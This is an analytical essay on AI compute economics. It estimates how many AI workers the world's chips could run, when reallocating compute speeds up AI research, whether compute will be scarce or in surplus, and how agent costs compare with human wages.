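Neither estimate of the elasticity is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they used a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied this ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in the same year imply that other research and development used about nine times as much compute as final training runs. Using the wrong ratio could bias both estimates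 if companies' priorities changed over the decade, though not if the true ratio stayed constant.

The first estimate is also less stable than Whitfill and Wu suggest. They call the results of their checks qualitatively similar, but calculating the price of compute one other way lowers the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89, across the threshold. Using only data from 2020 onward gives 1.49, with a large margin of error. The second version's estimate stays near or below zero in every check, though every check relies on the same assumption about research compute or has only a few data points.

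Much of the disagreement is about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If results from models a thousandth of the size of the largest one also hold for the largest one, a laboratory can run 1,000 experiments with the compute needed for one at full scale. If that number stays at 1,000, the supply of experiments will still limit the laboratory as its AI workforce grows. The limit would ease if AI researchers became steadily better at predicting large-scale results from small tests. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, more efficient algorithms alone do not increase the number of large experiments, because developers also use them to make the largest models more capable.

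Evidence from 2026 does not yet settle the question. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported that AI speeds up their research, according to Tadepalli, but they use different statistics. Anthropic rated how far AI had automated each of 378 kinds of task in its model research and development, but published only the combined results. Such data can show how much labor AI supplies without showing how much progress that labor produces when experiment compute is scarce.

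The effect of running more AI researchers is hard to isolate because AI companies are also growing. Anthropic spent nearly three times as much on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026 as in all of 2025. If its research sped up, the extra chips may be part of the reason. A better test would be to give some research teams many more AI workers while keeping their experiment compute fixed, then compare their progress with that of other teams.

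### When does moving compute give lasting acceleration?

Moving chips to AI researchers gives an immediate boost, but whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how much of the research AI can do. In the simplified research equation, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI workers, which multiplies research input by 2^f, where f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. The next doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research. If the number of chips and the human staff stay fixed, progress therefore accelerates only if f is greater than 1/r. AI would have to automate more than 80 percent of research tasks under Davidson's estimate of 1.25 for r, or 93 percent under Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07.

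The boost fades below the threshold. Suppose AI has automated half of the tasks, r is 1.25 and the laboratory uses ten times as many chips to run AI researchers. Research immediately becomes 3.2 times as fast. Each doubling of efficiency then slows the pace by about 19 percent, so progress returns to its original speed after five or six doublings. The laboratory keeps its better software, but it can't keep increasing its chips tenfold for long. Davidson also notes that automating half of research tasks gives a short-term boost, after which faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner.

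A laboratory could prolong the boost by moving more chips to running AI researchers each time efficiency doubles. If AI researchers start with 6 percent of its compute, as Dean projects for late 2027, the laboratory can double their share only four times, to 96 percent, which leaves almost nothing for experiments or training.

Moving compute can have a lasting effect if it takes the laboratory past the threshold. Suppose r is 1.25, AI has automated 75 percent of tasks and there are 10,000 AI workers per human researcher. Suppose also that longer reasoning raises the automated share to 90 percent but makes each worker use ten times as much compute. The simplified equation implies that research at first runs at half its previous speed. But its pace then rises by about 7 percent with each doubling of software efficiency, whereas without the switch it would fall by about 3 percent. Once software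 is about 100 times as efficient, research is faster than it would have been at that efficiency without the switch.

AI researchers that are expensive to run may also arrive earlier than cheap ones. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* gives the example of running 10 expensive AI researchers in 2029 instead of waiting until 2030 to run 10,000 cheaper ones. It suggests that this could slow the most dangerous part of takeoff, because fewer AI researchers would be running when the new ability first appeared. The numbers are illustrative, and a laboratory might soon make the expensive researchers cheaper.

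When tasks bottleneck one another, automating 80 or even 95 percent of the work is not enough for lasting acceleration if that share stops rising, because the remaining human work will eventually limit the pace of research. The laboratory has to keep making its AI more capable, which usually means continuing to use compute for training.

If labor and experiments are also complements, progress cannot keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips while ideas are getting harder to find, however the chips are divided between AI researchers and experiments. A laboratory running too few AI researchers would still gain from running more, but only until a shortage of experiments canceled out the benefit. Further acceleration would then require more chips or a way to learn steadily more from each experiment.

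## Is there enough compute to run AI workers across the economy?

Davidson found that runtime compute rarely limits automation because the chips used for a training run of 10³⁶ FLOP could run 10 trillion AI workers afterward. No company has come close to a run of that size. Today's chips could probably run 100 million to 500 million AI workers on tasks that current models can do, and far fewer if each task takes long reasoning. That is plenty for AI research but a small fraction of the world's workforce.

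### Counting the AI workers

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI started from sales of about 20 million and assumed that a chip takes three months to go into service. If it takes six months, the estimate falls to 12 million.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) reports that on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. Based on this, the calculation below uses 300,000 tokens per hour of human work, including reasoning tokens.

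1. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so 16 million of them peak at 1.6 × 10²² FLOP/s. If half run AI workers and they reach 10 percent of peak speed, they provide 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day.
2. A model with 100 billion active parameters takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. The chips can therefore process about 350 trillion tokens a day.
3. A human worker does eight one-hour tasks in a working day, which would take the AI 8 × 300,000 = 2.4 million tokens.
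4. Dividing 350 trillion by 2.4 million gives about 140 million AI workers.

GATE assumes 3.6 billion human workers, so this is about 4 percent of the workforce. Epoch AI expects the world's stock of chips to roughly triple again in 2026, which would raise the number of AI workers to about 430 million. The table shows how much the result depends on the length of reasoning.

| Tokens per one-hour task | AI workers, end of 2025 | AI workers, end of 2026 if chips triple |
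|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1.4 billion | 4.3 billion |
| 300,000 | 140 million | 430 million |
| 3 million | 14 million | 43 million |

Davidson's runtime requirement is roughly consistent with these numbers. Each AI worker in the calculation uses an average of 5.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s around the clock. Davidson's figure for easier tasks is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 2020 algorithms. Adjusting for five years of software progress at threefold a year and for an AI's 24-hour working day reduces it to about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s, about a quarter of the average used in the calculation.

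If Grok 4's training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP took 10⁷ seconds, the chips used for it could support only about 9 million AI workers, even if they ran models as efficiently as they trained them.

### How other estimates compare

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI could have run 7 million AI workers in 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It first estimated how many tokens GPT-5 processed in a day, in two ways. One used OpenAI's compute for running models, equivalent to about 480,000 H100s, which was enough for 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day. The other used ChatGPT's message counts, with an allowance for business customers, and gave about 20 trillion. The combined median was 19 trillion.

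Converting tokens into workers added more uncertainty. People think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. On that basis, OpenAI could run 80 million AI workers. The estimate from METR's tasks is 2.4 million to 24 million, because GPT-5 used many more tokens than a person would get through in the same time. Epoch AI combined the two approaches because the right number of tokens per worker varies by task. For example, GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking would take.

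The worldwide estimate assumes about 17 times as many chips for running models as OpenAI had. Multiplying 7 million by 17 gives roughly 120 million, close to the 140 million above. The two estimates are only partly independent, since both rely on METR's tasks.

Counting FLOP leaves out memory, which often limits how fast chips can run a model. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) accounts for this and covers Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which provided about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It supposes that all of them run Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with 32 billion active parameters.

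A model first processes its whole input at once, which mainly takes arithmetic. It then generates one token at a time. For each token, the chips have to fetch the parameters from memory, along with the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far. Epoch AI calculates the total time for arithmetic and for moving data. Operators can overlap the two, so the longer one determines how long the work takes.

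A rack of 72 GB200 chips could in theory generate about 640,000 tokens a second when each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Epoch AI lowered this figure to 400,000 after fitting its model to 111 real benchmark runs. At that speed, the 27,000 GB200 racks sold by the end of 2025 could generate about 11 billion tokens a second, and the GB300 racks bring the total to 20 billion.

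The table shows Epoch AI's results for three input lengths. The last column gives each result divided by the 2.4 million tokens a day used above, assuming all of those tokens are output.

| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Output tokens per second | AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 720 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 220 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 18 million |

Making the input 16 times longer cuts the number of AI workers by a factor of 40. An agent on a long job keeps adding to the text it has to read, so ten times as much reasoning could cut the number of workers more than tenfold.

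The last row is probably too pessimistic, because Epoch AI treats each request as new, while a real agent mostly rereads text the system has already processed. Storing the KV cache avoids repeating the arithmetic but takes up a lot of memory. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX InferenceXv3* describes how operators move parts of the cache to slower, cheaper memory.

More recently, Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many AI chips manufacturers can produce from 2025 through 2027, using projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to the chips. They then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. This gives 30 million to 170 million agents using the best models, according to Stewart (2026) in Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*. Because an agent can run for 168 hours a week, these agents could work as many hours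 as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With the cheaper model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents, matching the hours of 8 billion full-time employees.

These figures measure how many hours agents run rather than how much work they do. An agent that writes 35 tokens a second produces 126,000 tokens an hour. If an hour of human work takes 300,000 tokens, the agent needs almost two and a half hours to do it, and the range for the best models falls to about 60 million to 300 million AI workers. The estimate of 430 million for the end of 2026, calculated from FLOP, is therefore probably too high for the most capable models.

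*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a post from March 2026, gives a much lower figure of 6.8 million AI workers worldwide. It assumes each worker uses a similar number of tokens, 57.6 million a month, or nearly 3 million per working day. But one of its three methods divides AI companies' revenue of about $90 billion by the cost of an AI employee. This measures how many AI workers customers were paying for, which can be far below the number that the chips could run.

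### Shortage or glut?

In May 2026, Epoch AI expected demand for compute to outgrow supply. The number of tokens the world's chips could produce with a fixed model was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while the number that Google and other providers processed was growing about tenfold a year.

Epoch AI's figures do not show a general shortage of compute at that time. It cites an estimate that all providers together processed about 5 billion tokens a second, most of them input. At 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens, that is about 560 million output tokens a second, or 3 percent of the 20 billion the chips could generate. If both growth rates continued, demand would catch up with capacity in a little over three years.

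Software engineers could cause a shortage much sooner. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converts to about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. Some Apple engineers could spend up to $300 a day, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it at these rates, they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. With the longest inputs, the chips could supply only 500 million a second.

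Rising prices suggest that compute was already scarce in early 2026. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in the first months of the year, and attributes the increase mainly to Anthropic and OpenAI. Those two companies together used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers probably used less than half. The rest ran other companies' models, recommendation systems for social media and advertising, and AI for fields such as biology.

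A leading developer can increase its compute faster than the world's supply grows by renting chips that others would have used, but not for long. If Anthropic and OpenAI together start with 20 percent of the world's stock and quadruple their compute each year while that stock triples, they will have about 80 percent within five years. After that, they can grow no faster than chip production unless annual spending on chips and data centers, already approaching $1 trillion, more than doubles each year.

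Manufacturers cannot easily divert parts from other products either. The four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced chip packaging in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*.

Later evidence is mixed. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) that the capacity to run agents had grown nearly twice as much as computing power, which rose 2.6-fold. New chips have better memory and faster connections, which help agents more than raw arithmetic does. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* that the GB300 achieved a 20-fold gain over Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, on a benchmark of how many agents a system can support.

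Supply has thus grown faster than Epoch AI expected in May, though still more slowly than its estimate of demand. Agents are a growing part of that demand. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, compared with 1.4 trillion for people. Downing warns that agents' need to store text they have already read could worsen a shortage of memory.

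Li and Bye raise the opposite possibility, that the supply of compute will outgrow demand. If a fifth of the compute built through 2027 served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless demand grows faster, developers will have to cut prices or leave chips idle.

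The forecasts of a shortage and a glut differ mainly in how they measure demand. The number of tokens used has grown about tenfold a year. Revenue has grown more slowly, about fivefold a year, partly because the price of a token has fallen. A glut would mean that too few customers wanted AI workers at the current price, not that AI had replaced everyone it could. The AI might not be good enough, or firms might be slow to reorganize.

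### Can an AI worker cost more than a person?

Even with idle chips, a firm has little reason to replace an employee with an AI that costs more. The revenue estimate gives a rough idea of what a top agent costs. The estimate's range is consistent with the 30 million to 60 million agents that the chips could run with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If the estimate is based on those agents, each would bring in about $440,000 a year, or $50 for every hour it runs. At that price, an agent that takes two and a half hours to do an hour of human work would cost about $125 for that work, more than most people earn in an hour.

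Costs could also rise as AI takes on longer tasks. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord points out that METR's time horizons measure the length of tasks AI can complete, but not the cost of completing them. Over seven years, the number of parameters in leading models grew about 4,000-fold and tokens per task grew about 100,000-fold. Without better algorithms and chips, these increases together would have raised the cost of a task 400 million-fold.

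The relevant cost for automation is the cost per hour of human work replaced. If the length of tasks AI can do and the cost of doing them both triple each year, this hourly cost stays the same. If the cost per task instead rises fivefold, the hourly cost rises by two thirds each year, and an AI that is cheaper than a person on short tasks could be more expensive on long ones. Ord sees moderate evidence that hourly costs at the frontier are rising exponentially.

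*Agent economics*, a forum post that builds on Ord's work, shows how this could happen. Suppose an agent's chance of success halves for every h hours of task length, and it starts again whenever it fails. A task of t hours then takes 2^(t/h) attempts on average. If one attempt costs a fraction r of a person's wages for the task, AI is cheaper only when:

r × 2^(t/h) < 1

With h equal to one hour and r equal to 0.1, AI is cheaper for tasks of up to about 3.3 hours. Cutting the price tenfold extends the limit to 6.6 hours, and a second tenfold cut extends it to 10. Doubling h doubles the limit at the same price. The post concludes that reliability matters far more than price.

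The equation makes the extreme assumption that every failure means starting over, so it is most realistic for work where a mistake isn't noticed until the end.

### How fast are costs falling?

*AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting...*, a forum post replying to Ord, compares the cost of AI with the cost of a person on METR's tasks. The ratio of AI cost to human cost has not increased from one leading model to the next, measured at the task length each model completes half the time. Among the tasks that models completed, the ratio was no higher for long tasks than for short ones. Even when AI spending was capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task AI could complete doubled about every three months.

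The result with a spending limit is the strongest evidence against Ord's conclusion, because it shows that AI could do longer tasks without becoming more expensive relative to people. The comparison of completed tasks is weaker evidence because it leaves out tasks where AI spent a lot and failed. METR's tasks also come mostly from software, where an agent can often test its own work.

The price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen much faster than chip prices have risen. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. A newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* is 13-fold a year since 2023, based on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

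If using AI for a task costs ten times a person's wages today, the cost would fall to match those wages in about 17 months at the slowest of these rates and 11 months at the fastest. A 30 percent rise in chip prices would delay this by about five to eight weeks. However, a cheaper model that matches an older one on a benchmark may still do worse on real work, so the cost of replacing an employee could fall more slowly.

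AI can already do some skilled work cheaply. An hour of debugging by a software engineer costs $50 to $100, and Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 could do such a task for $1 to $10. The estimate covers only tokens, not the time someone spends checking the result. Even so, the difference is large enough that high costs at the frontier need not hold back automation everywhere.

### What a shortage does to the speed of automation

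If runtime compute is scarce, customers bid for it, and AI first automates the work where it saves the most money per FLOP. With a single model, this is also the work where it saves the most money per token. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Task | Wages saved per hour of work | Tokens needed | Wages saved per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | $30 | 30,000 | $1,000 |
| Debugging | $75 | 300,000 | $250 |
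| Research with long reasoning | $100 | 10 million | $10 |

At $5 per million tokens, AI is cheaper than a person for all three tasks. If scarcity raises the price to $20, people keep the research work, even though AI can do it and researchers earn the most. At $300, AI does only the translation. As supply grows and the price falls, the tasks switch to AI one after another.

There is then a delay between AI being able to do a task and AI replacing the people who do it. Suppose AI can do a fifth of the world's work, which would take 720 million AI workers. The table shows how long it would take to reach that number from the end-2025 estimates. The third column assumes that only the stock of chips grows, by 3.3-fold a year, the average rate since 2022 in Epoch AI's *AI chip production*. The last column assumes that the compute each task needs also falls fivefold a year.

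| Tokens per one-hour task | AI workers at the start | Gap if only chips improve | Gap if compute per task also falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 140 million | 16 months | 7 months |
| 3 million | 14 million | 39 months | 17 months |
| 30 million | 1.4 million | 62 months | 27 months |

For work that AI can do with moderate reasoning, a shortage of compute would therefore delay automation by about a year. For work that takes 100 times as many tokens, the delay could be two to five years. The calculation uses a fivefold rate, at the low end of the measured fall in prices, because some of that fall comes from cheaper chips, which are already counted separately.

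Scarce compute would probably also lengthen takeoff. Davidson's definition of automation requires both capable AI and enough compute to run it, so a shortage delays the start and the end of takeoff. It would probably delay the end more, because full automation takes five times as many AI workers as replacing a fifth of the workforce, and the hardest tasks are likely to need the longest reasoning. The shortage would barely slow AI research, which needs few AI workers, and better algorithms from that research could then shorten the delay for the rest of the economy.

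In late 2026, a lack of ability or adoption seems to explain more of the gap than a lack of compute. Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, according to a November summary in its *Our latest work*. Many workers also do not use AI for tasks it can already do. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of data-entry keyers, bookkeepers and others in the most exposed jobs. These workers used AI for three times as large a share of their suitable tasks as people in less exposed jobs did, but still used only part of its potential.

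### Serving customers now or training for later

Moving compute from training to serving customers speeds up automation right away only if customers want more AI workers than the chips already serving them can run, and those workers cost less than the wages they would save. If the AI is not good enough or firms are not ready to use it, the extra chips do little.

Moving compute from training to serving customers makes a developer's next model weaker or delays it. Suppose a developer splits its compute equally between the two, then moves half of the training share to serving customers. It can immediately run 50 percent more AI workers, but it has half as much compute for training. If its total compute quadruples every year, each future training run happens about six months later than it otherwise would have.

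Less training also means that future AI workers need more compute to run. Offsetting a tenfold cut in training compute takes roughly 10 to 30 times as much runtime compute, so offsetting a halving takes about 2 to 2.8 times as much. Once the next model is in use, the developer would have 50 percent more chips for customers, but each task would need at least twice the compute. The developer could therefore run 25 to 46 percent fewer AI workers at the same level of performance than if it had kept the equal split.

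Income from customers can reverse this if it pays for enough new chips. In this example, the developer would need about 15 to 28 percent more total compute by the time it trains the next model. A fast-growing company might manage that, especially while it can rent chips from others. Worldwide, the extra income helps much less when memory and packaging limit chip production. One developer's new chips then come largely from other users, and automation speeds up only if those chips replace more human work than they did before.
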